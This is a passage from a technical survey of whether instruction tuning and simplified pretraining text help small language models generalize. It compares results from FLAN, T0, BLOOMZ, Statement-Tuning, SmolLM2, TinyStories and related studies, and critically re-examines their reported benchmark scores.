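Some of the BLOOMZ gain may come from an unfairly low baseline. Even the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scored near chance on the held-out tasks, which Sutawika and colleagues attribute to zero-shot testing with prompts not adapted to the model. A tuned model, unlike its base model, has been trained on prompts in this style.

In their main results, Wei and colleagues tested FLAN's base model with the prompts from the GPT-3 work because it could not handle natural instructions. If they also used those prompts when comparing model sizes, the small base models would have been a stronger baseline than the base models of T0 and BLOOMZ were.

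Wang and colleagues provide a rough estimate of how much this matters. They also tested their models on a second collection of tasks that uses the GPT-3 prompts, which GPT-3's developers had adjusted by hand to get good scores from a base model. Tuning raised the 4.8-billion-parameter next-token decoder from 44.2 to 50.4 percent, a gain of 6 points, compared with 9 on the first collection. The comparison is not exact, because the two collections contain different tasks and three datasets in the second were also in the tuning data. But the decoder still gained with these prompts, so better prompts for the base model probably explain only part of the conflict between FLAN and T0.

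### Prompt variety and training settings

The T0 team tested whether varied prompts help by changing the number of prompts per tuning dataset. Using one prompt per dataset substantially improved performance on held-out tasks. Raising the average to 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, such as asking the model to write a question for a given answer, improved it on 9.

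FLAN's developers had found that extra prompts made almost no difference. Sanh, Webson and colleagues suspected that T0's prompts helped more because they were more varied. One, for example, involves an administrator of a question website who wants to know whether to merge two posts. But variety cannot be essential, since T0 improved with only one prompt per dataset. That experiment used the 11-billion-parameter encoder-decoder, so it does not show whether T0's prompts would have helped FLAN's 8-billion-parameter decoder.

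Training settings are a plausible explanation because they can change the result a great deal. For example, Wang and colleagues tuned their models with and without dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. This discourages the model from relying too heavily on any one feature of the training data, and the models generalized much better with dropout.

The choice of loss also affects the results of instruction tuning. Conventionally, the model learns only from errors in predicting the response, not the prompt. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tried many other ways of weighting the two kinds of error on five models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, tuned on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, averaged 53.2 on five benchmarks with the conventional loss and 64.0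 with the best weighting. The average improvement over the conventional loss was about 6.6 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit because the team picked the best of many weightings by their scores on the same benchmarks. Even so, a researcher who changed only the loss could have reached a different conclusion about how well tuning works on a given model.

FLAN's results show that its tuning recipe harmed its small models, but the cause is still unknown. T0 and BLOOMZ trained on about 50 times as many tuning tokens as FLAN, and T0's learning rate was over 30 times higher, but none of these studies isolated the effect of either difference in a model like the 8-billion-parameter FLAN. Nor did anyone tune the same small decoder on both teams' data to separate the effect of the prompts from that of the tasks.

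### Separating many tasks from written instructions

Instruction tuning is training on many tasks (multi-task training) with each task described in words. When Wei and colleagues removed these instructions from the tuning data of a 137-billion-parameter model, or replaced them with the name of the dataset, the model did substantially worse on held-out tasks.

Albalak, Shrivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficiency with a Single GPU*, asked the same question about models with fewer than 500 million parameters. They used two sizes of BART, an encoder-decoder, with 139 million and 406 million parameters. They also used BART0++, a 406-million-parameter BART that other researchers had already tuned on T0-style prompts. A shorter version, *An Exploration of Methods for Zero-shot Transfer in Small Language Models*, appeared at a 2022 NeurIPS workshop.

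They used 46 dialogue tasks, such as identifying a speaker's intent or writing a reply that contains given keywords. In each of three splits, they tuned on 40 tasks and tested on the other six, repeating every experiment with three seeds. They called this stage in-domain training because all the tasks involved dialogue.

| Change | Average relative gain |
|---|---|
| General multi-task training (BART0++ against BART of the same size) | 31% |
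| In-domain multi-task training, without instructions | 37.6% |
| Adding instructions to the in-domain training | About 2% |

The reported 31 percent average gain from general multi-task training is the mean of a 57 percent relative gain on classification tasks and a 5 percent relative gain on tasks that required writing text. Classification accuracy rose by 14.5 points from a base of about 25 percent. BART0++ beat every other model on the summarization test. That test was held out from the dialogue training, but BART0++ had already trained on summarization, the only writing task in a training set made up almost entirely of classification.

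Instructions had small and inconsistent effects. The 139-million-parameter BART improved by 3 percent on writing tasks but lost 1 percent on classification. The 406-million-parameter version gained 4 percent on classification but lost 2 percent on writing. These changes average out to a gain, and they are much smaller than the loss of about 10 percent that Albalak and colleagues cite for FLAN's small models.

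BART0++ learned from prompts in ordinary language, so the 31 percent in the table does not measure the effect of general multi-task training without instructions. Only the in-domain comparison separates the effect of multi-task training from that of instructions, and even there, the version without instructions kept a template that indicated the form of the answer. Such a template may give the model much of the information that an instruction would.

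Model size made a large difference only after tuning. The two BART models started with nearly the same scores, then in-domain training raised the smaller one by 6.5 points on average and the larger one by 13.3. BLOOMZ shows the same pattern at a much larger scale, with both sizes improving and the larger model improving more.

### Turning tasks into true-or-false statements

An encoder on its own does not write answers, so researchers had usually given it a separate output layer for each task. Elshabrawy, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Natural Zero-Shot Prompting on Encoder Models via Statement-Tuning*, replaced these with one layer that judges whether a statement is true. To classify a review, for example, the user would write two statements, one saying that the review is positive and one saying that it is negative. The model gives each a probability of being true, and the more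 probable statement supplies the answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(\text{true} \mid s(x, y))$$

Here x is the input, y is a possible answer, and s(x, y) is the statement that combines them. The method works for any task with a fixed list of possible answers, including tasks not used in tuning, but it cannot produce a translation or a summary.

The team tuned two sizes of RoBERTa, an encoder pretrained to fill in missing words, with 125 million and 355 million parameters. They built the statements from 16 existing datasets covering nine types of task, without using a larger model to write them. Five of the seven test datasets covered types of task absent from the tuning, while the other two covered familiar types with new material. The team presented the results as evidence that the emergent ability to solve unseen tasks also exists in much smaller models.

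With 1,000 statements from each dataset, about 16,000 in all, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 71.1 percent on the seven tests. With 10,000 from each, it averaged 73.4 percent, compared with 70.5 for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 and 70.9 for Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The smaller RoBERTa reached 65.4. Elshabrawy and colleagues used the test scores to choose the best number of statements, but the result at 1,000 statements is high enough that this choice made little difference.

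The larger RoBERTa's lead over the large models comes entirely from FigQA, a test in which a model chooses which of two interpretations fits a figure of speech. Guessing would get 50 percent. RoBERTa scored 73 percent, while all 12 comparison models scored between 38 and 47 percent, whether they had 60 million or 70 billion parameters, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Without FigQA, RoBERTa averages 73.4 percent, behind Llama at 75.2 and Qwen at 75.7. With 355 million parameters, it is still remarkably close to a model with 70 billion.

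Elshabrawy and colleagues used random guessing as the zero-shot baseline instead of a score from before tuning, because an untuned RoBERTa has no way to judge statements. Their results show that a tuned 125-million-parameter model can solve tasks left out of the tuning, but they don't show how much of the required knowledge the base model already had.

They also varied the tuning data. With about 100,000 statements in total, they increased the number of task types from three to nine, and the average score rose from 26.0 to 61.2. This average is a geometric mean, so it is not comparable with the scores above. Most of the gain came from adding question answering as the fourth type, which brought the score to 58.8. The remaining five types together added little more than 2 points. A wider range of statement templates did not raise the average but made it more stable.

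Too much tuning made both models worse. At 50,000 statements per dataset, the 125-million-parameter model fell from its peak of 65.4 percent to 58.5, and the 355-million-parameter model fell from 73.4 to 68.2. The smaller model peaked with less data. Elshabrawy and colleagues connect this to FLAN's capacity explanation. The results fit the idea that a small model can overfit the tuning tasks, but they do not show that this happened to FLAN.

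### The same data for encoders and decoders

The English study compared its encoders with chat models that had learned from other data. A later study removed much of this difference. Elshabrawy, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Statement-Tuning Enables Efficient Cross-lingual Generalization in Encoder-only Models*, tuned encoders on statements in 11 languages and tuned decoders on instructions made from the same datasets. These are some of their results, as average accuracy across languages, with the scores expected from guessing:

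| Model | Type | Parameters | XCOPA (cause and effect) | XNLI (inference) | XStoryCloze (story endings) | XWinograd (pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Encoder | 110 million | 52.5 | 34.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| XLM-R base | Encoder | 250 million | 56.7 | 35.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |
| mDeBERTa | Encoder | 276 million | 65.5 | 47.8 | 73.5 | 54.8 |
| XLM-R large | Encoder | 560 million | 64.4 | 45.8 | 78.8 | 54.3 |
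| Qwen2 | Decoder | 500 million | 53.1 | 33.6 | 50.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen2 | Decoder | 1.5 billion | 53.4 | 34.7 | 51.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | Decoder | 70 billion | 62.2 | 41.7 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| Guessing | | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On three of the four tests, the small decoders stayed close to chance while two encoders of similar or smaller size did well, even though the tuning data came from the same sources. The smallest size at which a model can do these tasks after tuning therefore depends on its architecture and the form of the tuning.

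Elshabrawy and colleagues conclude that this kind of generalization also requires effective pretraining. XLM-R base and mDeBERTa are almost the same size, but mDeBERTa did far better on everything except pronouns. The smallest encoder, mBERT, was near chance throughout.

All four encoders had trouble with pronouns. The team attributes this to the tuning data, in which few tasks had much to do with working out what a pronoun refers to. The decoders had no more practice at it during tuning, yet the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 scored 67 percent, so it may have learned the skill in pretraining. This seriously qualifies the claim that small encoders solve unseen tasks, since they failed on the task that least resembled their tuning data.

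### Tuning within a budget of 100 million words

Most small models now train on far more text than a person could hear or read in a lifetime. Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) entered *CLASS-IT* in a challenge that limits training text to 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by age ten. They trained decoders with 100 million and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, repeated eight times, and then tuned them for ten passes through two datasets. One contained 38,802 pairs of remarks from recorded telephone conversations. For the other, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote questions and answers about Simple Wikipedia articles.

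Instruction tuning brought small gains when Capone and colleagues then trained the models further on specific language-understanding tasks, but no consistent gain in zero-shot tests. They suspect that tuning made the models specialize in conversation and question answering at the expense of more general language ability.

The zero-shot tests did not test instruction following, however. Most compared the probabilities the model gave to different texts, for example to see whether it rated a grammatical sentence as more likely than an ungrammatical one. Others compared its predictions with human reading times. A model could learn to follow instructions without improving on either kind of test. The study gives little reason to expect tuning to improve the general language skills of a model with so little pretraining, but it leaves open whether such a model can learn to carry out a new kind of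 task.

Using Llama also complicates the 100-million-word limit, which counts the words Llama generated but not the far larger amount of text Llama was trained on.

### Small models since 2025

Developers now release instruction-tuned models at sizes where FLAN found that tuning only hurt performance. IBM's Granite family includes a version with 350 million parameters. *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) compares nine models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, and lists Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5 2B as the strongest. When researchers have compared a base model of this size with its tuned version, tuning has usually helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

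*SmolLM2* (2025), the technical report on a family of small decoders, gives scores for the base and tuned versions of three models. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, ARC tests science, and HellaSwag is the sentence-completion test on which T0 also struggled.

| Test | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion: base → tuned | Llama 3.2, 1 billion: base → tuned | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion: base → tuned |
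|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.1 → 48.8 | 7.6 → 37.4 | 61.7 → 63.3 |
| MATH | 11.6 → 21.0 | 3.3 → 19.5 | 34.3 → 19.6 |
| HumanEval | 22.6 → 28.1 | 18.9 → 33.5 | 37.2 → 30.5 |
| ARC | 60.5 → 51.7 | 49.2 → 41.6 | 58.5 → 46.2 |
| HellaSwag | 68.7 → 66.1 | 61.2 → 56.1 | 66.4 → 60.9 |

Two of the three models improved on all the mathematics and programming tests, in one case almost fivefold. All three got worse on science questions (ARC) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). Someone who looked only at those two tests would conclude, as the FLAN paper did, that instruction tuning harms small models.

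The gains in mathematics don't show that tuning generalizes to held-out tasks, since SmolLM2's developers included mathematics in the tuning data and chose one source because it raised GSM8K scores. They had also pretrained the model on an expanded version of GSM8K's training problems. Another of their datasets contains 36,000 instructions with detailed constraints, modeled on those in IFEval, a popular test of instruction following. They removed examples that shared long runs of words with IFEval, but the model had still trained on the same type of task.

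Larger models generated much of this data. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated a million conversations for SmolLM2's tuning set, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generated the constrained instructions, about a million summaries and 600,000 rewritten texts. For the 135-million and 360-million-parameter versions, the developers removed the harder examples to suit the models' capacity. Researchers adapted the datasets for FLAN and T0 by hand, so part of the progress since then may come from better sources of training data.

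In some model families, a larger model influences the smaller ones before instruction tuning. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters that the French company Mistral made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. When the base model has already learned from a larger model, comparing it with its tuned version doesn't show what a small model can learn by itself.

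SmolLM2's parameter count also understates its training compute. The model has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ operations by the formula C ≈ 6ND. That is almost as much as the 1.3 × 10²³ listed for the 68-billion-parameter FLAN, the smallest FLAN model that benefited from tuning. After about 8 trillion tokens, the developers noticed that the base model scored above chance on a four-option exam format that small models usually have trouble with. They took this as a sign that long training can give small models abilities usually associated with larger ones.

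More recent comparisons mostly favor tuning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on identifying what a user wants. The tuned version beat its base model in all six matched pairs, by 0.012 to 0.095 on a combined score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 0.632, ahead of every base model in the 7-billion-parameter class. However, intent classification is a common task, and there is no evidence that these models' tuning data excluded it.

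*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) found that small models gained more from tuning than large ones, the opposite of the pattern in FLAN and BLOOMZ. On 500 mathematics problems, tuning raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 29.0 to 67.2 percent and a SmolLM model of the same size from 72.0 to 86.2, while large models gained little. On GSM8K, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 95.4 percent to 91.5 after tuning. Each model had 20 attempts at a problem and needed only one correct answer, so the large base models had almost no room to improve. The tuning data probably also included mathematics. These results therefore do not contradict those from BLOOMZ, where the gain on held-out tasks grew with model size.

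A commercial model's scores are hard to attribute to instruction tuning alone because developers now combine it with other methods. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) describes Granite-4.0-350M as having gone through instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and model merging. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can make models this small less accurate. In *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a 135-million-parameter model pretrained on 13 billion tokens rarely solved GSM8K problems, and rewarding it for correct answers lowered its accuracy further. Other current models of that size had trained on 46 to 154 times as many tokens.

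The newer models are much better than those of 2022, but their developers seldom hold out whole types of task from training, so the controlled experiments are still the best evidence about generalization. The table includes both these experiments and the recent comparisons in which we can't tell whether a task was new to the model.

| Study | Parameters | Architecture | Tuning data and its origin | Held-out test | Result |
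|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, Wei and colleagues | 422 million to 137 billion | Decoder | About 40 tasks, 0.25 billion tokens; existing datasets | NLI, commonsense, factual questions | Loss up to 8 billion; gain at 68 and 137 billion |
| T0, Webson and colleagues | 3 and 11 billion | Encoder-decoder | 39 datasets, 13 billion tokens; existing datasets | NLI, pronouns, word senses, sentence completion | Gain at both sizes |
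| Wang and colleagues | 4.8 and 11 billion | Decoders and encoder-decoder | T0's data, 13 billion tokens | Same as T0 | 9-point gain in a 4.8-billion decoder |
| BLOOMZ, Sutawika and colleagues | 560 million to 176 billion | Decoder | T0's data extended to 46 languages, 13 billion tokens; existing datasets | NLI, pronouns, sentence completion | Gain at every size, growing with size |
| Albalak and colleagues | 139 and 406 million | Encoder-decoder | 40 dialogue tasks; existing datasets | 6 dialogue tasks in each of 3 splits | Large gain from many tasks; about 2% from instructions |
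| Statement-Tuning, Elshabrawy and colleagues | 125 and 355 million | Encoder | 16,000 to 800,000 statements; existing datasets | 5 new types of task, 2 familiar ones | Averages of 65.4% and 73.4% at best; no untuned score |
| Multilingual Statement-Tuning, Elshabrawy and colleagues | 110 to 560 million | Encoder | Up to 1,500 examples per task and language; existing datasets | 4 multilingual tests | Two encoders well above chance on 3 tests; all weak on pronouns |
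| CLASS-IT, Capone and colleagues | 100 and 140 million | Decoder | Conversations, plus questions and answers by a 3-billion Llama | Grammar, world knowledge, reading times | No consistent zero-shot gain |
| *SmolLM2* | 1.7 billion | Decoder | Over a million examples, many by models of 72 and 405 billion | None confirmed as held out | Mathematics and programming up; science and sentence completion down |
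| *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* | Below 9 billion | Various published models | Developers' own data | Intent classification, not confirmed as held out | Gain in all 6 pairs |

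## Testing whether simpler pretraining data lowers the size needed

Besides instruction tuning, researchers have tried to improve small models by changing the pretraining text. Ordinary web text ranges from recipes to case law, and a small model may use its limited parameters on rare words and scattered facts before it has learned how sentences fit together. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) suggested that small models write incoherent English for this reason. If so, a small model trained on simpler English should have abilities that otherwise appear only in larger models.

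This is similar to the capacity explanation for FLAN's results, except that the pretraining text is supposed to use up the model's capacity, rather than the tuning tasks. Almost all the models below are base models, so instruction tuning didn't affect their scores.

### A corpus filtered by vocabulary

Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, started from a list of 21,036 words from transcripts of speech to children. They searched SlimPajama, a large public collection of web pages, books and code, for passages in which at most 1.5 percent of the words were missing from the list. Whenever a passage went over that limit, they ended it and began a new one at the next sentence. This gave them one dataset of 22 billion tokens and another of 2.1 billion.

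The researchers trained two decoders, with 100 million and 165 million parameters, on the larger dataset. In a second experiment, they trained 36 decoders with 1 million to 165 million parameters on 2.1 billion tokens each. Half were trained on filtered text ("simple" models) and half on unfiltered SlimPajama ("regular" models).

The team gave the models eight tests, each in a full version and a filtered version. The filtered version kept only the questions that used no words outside the list, so that unfamiliar vocabulary would not put the simple models at a disadvantage. For comparison, the team also tested models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from Pythia and OPT, two families of decoders trained on ordinary text.

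In an earlier paper, *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, the same group (Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues, 2023) found that pretraining on text filtered with the word list benefited encoders with as few as 1.25 million parameters. But they trained each encoder further on the task it was tested on, so the result does not show whether such pretraining helps with unseen tasks.

### Recalculating the averages

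On the filtered tests, the simple model with 165 million parameters averaged 0.64, and Pythia with 1 billion parameters averaged 0.62. Muckatira and colleagues concluded that simplifying the language lets zero-shot abilities emerge in models of limited size. The individual scores are less clear-cut. In this table, "Simple" means the 165-million-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens.

| Test | Chance | Simple, filtered | Pythia 1B, filtered | Simple, full | Pythia 160M, full |
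|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| RTE (inference, two options) | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| MNLI (inference, three options) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
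| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Average without RTE | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The simple model beat Pythia 1B on two of the eight filtered tests, tied on two and lost on four. Its average is higher only because of RTE. Without that test, Pythia 1B averages 0.63 and the simple model 0.62.

The filtered RTE test is probably very small. Muckatira and colleagues do not report how many questions were left after filtering, but the eight models they compared obtained only five different scores: 0.50, 0.57, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.79. These would be consistent with 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 correct answers out of 14. No smaller set could produce all five scores, though a set of 28 would also fit. With 14 questions, the simple model's lead over Pythia 1B is only four answers. A model that guessed would get at least 11 of 14 right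 about 3 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of eight guessing models would do so is about 20 percent. With 28 questions, luck would be a much less likely explanation. On the full RTE test, the simple model scored 0.56.

By the same reasoning, the filtered MRPC test could have 24 questions and the COPA test 41, though both could have more.

The MRPC scores do not show any ability to recognize paraphrases. The chance level of 0.50 is misleading because most pairs in the test are paraphrases. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) reports that always giving the most common answer would score 0.681 on MRPC, 0.539 on RTE and 0.331 on MNLI. On the full tests, the simple model matched these scores on MRPC and MNLI and was only slightly higher on RTE. No model in the comparison scored above 0.37 on MNLI, including OPT with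 1.3 billion parameters.

The sentiment scores look suspicious too. The simple model scored 0.49 on the full test and 0.64 on the filtered one, while Pythia 160M scored 0.51 and 0.36. On each test, the two models' scores add up to 1. That would happen if one model labeled every review positive, the other labeled every review negative, and the filter left an uneven mix of positive and negative reviews.

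On the filtered versions of the four remaining benchmarks (COPA, ARC-Easy, BLiMP and PIQA), the simple model averages about 0.67, between Pythia 160M at 0.61 and Pythia 410M at 0.68. This is a good result for a model trained on much less text than Pythia, but it means the simple model roughly matches a model two and a half times its size, not six times. On the full versions, it averages 0.61, slightly below Pythia 160M at 0.62.

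Adding worked examples to the prompt did not help the model pretrained on simpler data. Muckatira and colleagues tried up to four examples and averaged the filtered scores on every test except BLiMP. The model's average fell from 0.62 with no examples to 0.54 with four, while Pythia 1B's rose from 0.59 to 0.60. They concluded that few-shot learning may need larger models even when the language is simple.

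### Models of the same size on the same amount of text

Pythia and OPT differ from the simple models in much more than vocabulary. The second experiment is a fairer test because its simple and regular models had the same sizes, number of training tokens and training settings. The table compares the largest simple and regular models, both with 165 million parameters. Its last column gives the smallest simple model that scored at least as well as the largest regular model.

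| Test | Simple | Regular | Smallest simple model to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, filtered | 0.653 | 0.565 | 6 million |
| PIQA, full | 0.642 | 0.596 | 32 million |
| BLiMP, filtered | 0.794 | 0.768 | 32 million |
| BLiMP, full | 0.774 | 0.771 | 165 million |
| ARC-Easy, filtered | 0.398 | 0.372 | 98 million |
| ARC-Easy, full | 0.330 | 0.370 | None |

This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparison with Pythia. On all three filtered tests, a simple model matched a larger regular one, and on physical common sense the regular model was more than twenty times as large. The simple model's advantage was smaller on the full physical common sense test. On the full grammar test the two kinds of model were about equal, and on the full science test the simple model did worse.

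The sources of the text, rather than its vocabulary, may explain the results. Books supplied 51 percent of the filtered text but only 4 percent of the unfiltered text, while filtering cut Wikipedia's share from about 4 percent to 0.1 percent. Training on more novels might help a model with everyday physical situations, and losing Wikipedia might hurt it on science questions. To separate the effects of vocabulary and source, researchers would have to draw both datasets from the same mixture of books and web pages. Muckatira and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at each size, so they could not measure how much scores vary between training runs.

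Their perplexity measurements support part of the hypothesis. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The regular 1-million-parameter models had lower perplexity on filtered text than on ordinary text, for example 163 against 193, which fits the idea that varied text is especially hard for tiny models. At 165 million parameters the order was reversed, with 34 on filtered text and 29 on ordinary text, perhaps because so much of the filtered text came from books.

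### Stories written by a larger model

Eldan and Li simplified the language much further. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. The stories were very repetitive by default, so each prompt specified a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words, and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending.

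Eldan and Li tested models trained on the stories by giving them the beginnings of about 50 new stories and having GPT-4 grade the continuations out of 10. Consistency in the table means how well the continuation fits the beginning. The three TinyStories models have eight layers each.

| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1 million | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| TinyStories | 2.5 million | 7.2 | 7.1 |
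| TinyStories | 8.3 million | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 125 million | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | 8.8 | 9.9 |

A model with 2.5 million parameters beat one 300 times its size. Another comparison used a story in which a girl tastes her friend's soup and makes a face. In the continuation by a TinyStories model with 28 million parameters, the girl finds the soup bitter and her friend offers her bread and cheese instead. In the continuation by GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the friend tells her that soup must be "fresh like your daughter".

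Consistency rose steeply between 1 million and 2.5 million parameters, and Eldan and Li describe it as emerging there. Simpler training data may therefore move a jump to a smaller size without making it less steep, although two neighboring sizes are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

The comparison favors the TinyStories models because the test stories resembled their training data, while GPT-2 had trained on general web text. The stories also share phrasing as well as vocabulary. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that 59 percent of the stories in TinyStories contain the phrase "Once upon a time". Because much larger models wrote the training data, the result doesn't show what a small model can learn from human-written text. Muckatira and colleagues filtered existing text partly to avoid this dependence on larger models.

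Eldan and Li also made a version with instructions, TinyStories-Instruct, which is the only training data discussed here that includes them. Each story follows a request that may include a summary, a sentence to use or a list of words. The 2.5-million-parameter model scored 6.9 out of 10 for following new requests, compared with 9.3 for GPT-4. But the requests were "unseen" only in the weakest sense, because they all asked for children's stories, a task the model had practiced throughout its training.

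### Simple wording and predictable text

Later experiments tested which kind of simplicity matters. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write two sets of stories from nearly identical templates. One set used children's vocabulary, and the other used words from the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. They then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting token embeddings, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge how coherent the models' continuations were.

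The models trained on adult stories did about as well as those trained on children's stories, and they became coherent sooner. With 33 million parameters, the adult-story model matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama on prompts from the adult-story dataset. So small models did not need easy words and short sentences in their training data to become coherent.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that the text has to be statistically simple. They counted the distinct short sequences of tokens (n-grams) in equal samples of each dataset. The synthetic stories contained far fewer than web text, and models trained on the stories came much closer to the coherence of their training data. This is a correlation, and the two groups of datasets also differ in other ways. For instance, web text is noisier, and the judge rated the text itself less coherent. The experiment provides stronger evidence against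 readability as the explanation than for statistical simplicity.

The models wrote much less coherently when prompts came from a dataset they had not been trained on, even when a model trained on adult stories had to continue a children's story. The main exception was between TinyStories and the new children's stories, which were made in almost the same way. Many of the short sequences the models wrote were absent from the training data, so they were not merely copying, but they could recombine what they had learned only within a narrow range of text.

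Velasco and Roque kept the subject matter constant and changed the wording. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama rewrite about 2 billion tokens of educational web pages in simpler English, paragraph by paragraph, and trained models with 28 million to 500 million parameters on either the originals or the rewrites. At 28 million parameters, the model trained on the originals was slightly ahead on five of eight zero-shot tests, including grammar, ARC-Easy and PIQA, although the smallest models should have benefited most from the rewrites if complicated wording overloads small models. After further training on seven language-understanding tasks, the two models averaged 67.4 and 67.1. At 256 million parameters, the model trained on the originals scored 42.1 percent on ARC-Easy, and the model trained on the rewrites scored 38.8 percent.

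These tests used ordinary wording, which may have put the models trained on rewrites at a disadvantage. Still, the study suggests that simplifying sentences is not enough when the range of topics stays the same. Muckatira and colleagues' filter also narrowed the topics, because limiting text to the vocabulary of speech to children would probably exclude a passage about kidney disease or contract law.

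The match between training text and test text matters even within speech to children. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on recordings from children's homes. A model trained on the speech around one child predicted that speech much better than the speech around other children. A table of five-word sequences reproduced most of this pattern, so which words occur together explains much of the specialization. Training on recordings from several homes improved prediction of speech pooled from all of them, but did not improve grammar test results as clearly.

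### A narrower task or the same ability

For models trained on ordinary English, the filtered tests were about as hard as the full ones. Pythia 1B averaged 0.61 on the full tests and 0.62 on the filtered ones, and Pythia 160M did slightly worse on the filtered ones. The results on the filtered tests therefore can't be dismissed by saying that the questions were easier. The simple models did have a narrower language to learn, which made their task easier.

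Some small models did as well as ordinary models several times their size when tested in the simplified language, but most of that advantage disappeared outside it. This suggests that simpler pretraining data lowers the size needed for a narrower task, rather than giving a smaller model the same ability. PIQA is the best counterexample, since the models trained on simpler data kept a lead on its full version, but the larger share of books in their training data could explain that.

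The eight tests were also poorly suited to detecting emergent abilities. Showing that a threshold has moved requires a task that small ordinary models fail and larger ones pass. Pythia 160M was already above chance on COPA, ARC-Easy, BLiMP and PIQA, while even the largest comparison models failed MRPC and MNLI. The clearest candidate is sentiment, on which OPT scored 0.82 on the full test with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.53 with 125 million. The simple models scored 0.49 with 165 million parameters and 0.60 with 100 million, so the larger one showed no sign of this ability despite its simpler pretraining text.

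None of this shows whether simpler pretraining data would make instruction tuning work at a smaller model size. Muckatira and colleagues left that question to future work. The CLASS-IT models did combine a small pretraining corpus with instruction tuning, but there were no matching models pretrained on more varied text. A direct test would take matched models pretrained on simple or regular text, tune them on the same instructions, written in words both had seen in pretraining, and evaluate them on held-out tasks in simple and ordinary English.

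## Finding out whether instruction tuning adds an ability or gives access to one

When a small model solves a held-out task only after instruction tuning, the tuning may have taught it something the task requires, or the base model may already have had the ability but not responded to the prompt as a request. For example, a base model given the question "Does the first sentence imply the second?" may continue with another question, as in an exam paper. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation.

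Worked examples help separate these explanations because they show a base model what the task is without changing its parameters. If tuning only gives access, the base model should succeed with examples on every task the tuned model can do without them. If tuning adds abilities, the base model should stay at chance on some of those tasks however well researchers prompt it. Success shows that the base model already had the ability, but failure is less conclusive because the model may only have needed better examples or more of them.

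### The in-context-learning thesis

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2024), Lu and colleagues argued that many abilities others had called emergent result from in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one on recalling facts about Hinduism and one on the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves performance but does not produce genuine reasoning.

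Berti and colleagues doubt that this holds for newer models, and point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model, scored 96.4 percent on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. To find out where such an ability came from, researchers have to compare a tuned model with its own base model, because a high score alone is not enough to tell.

### Ninety tuned models

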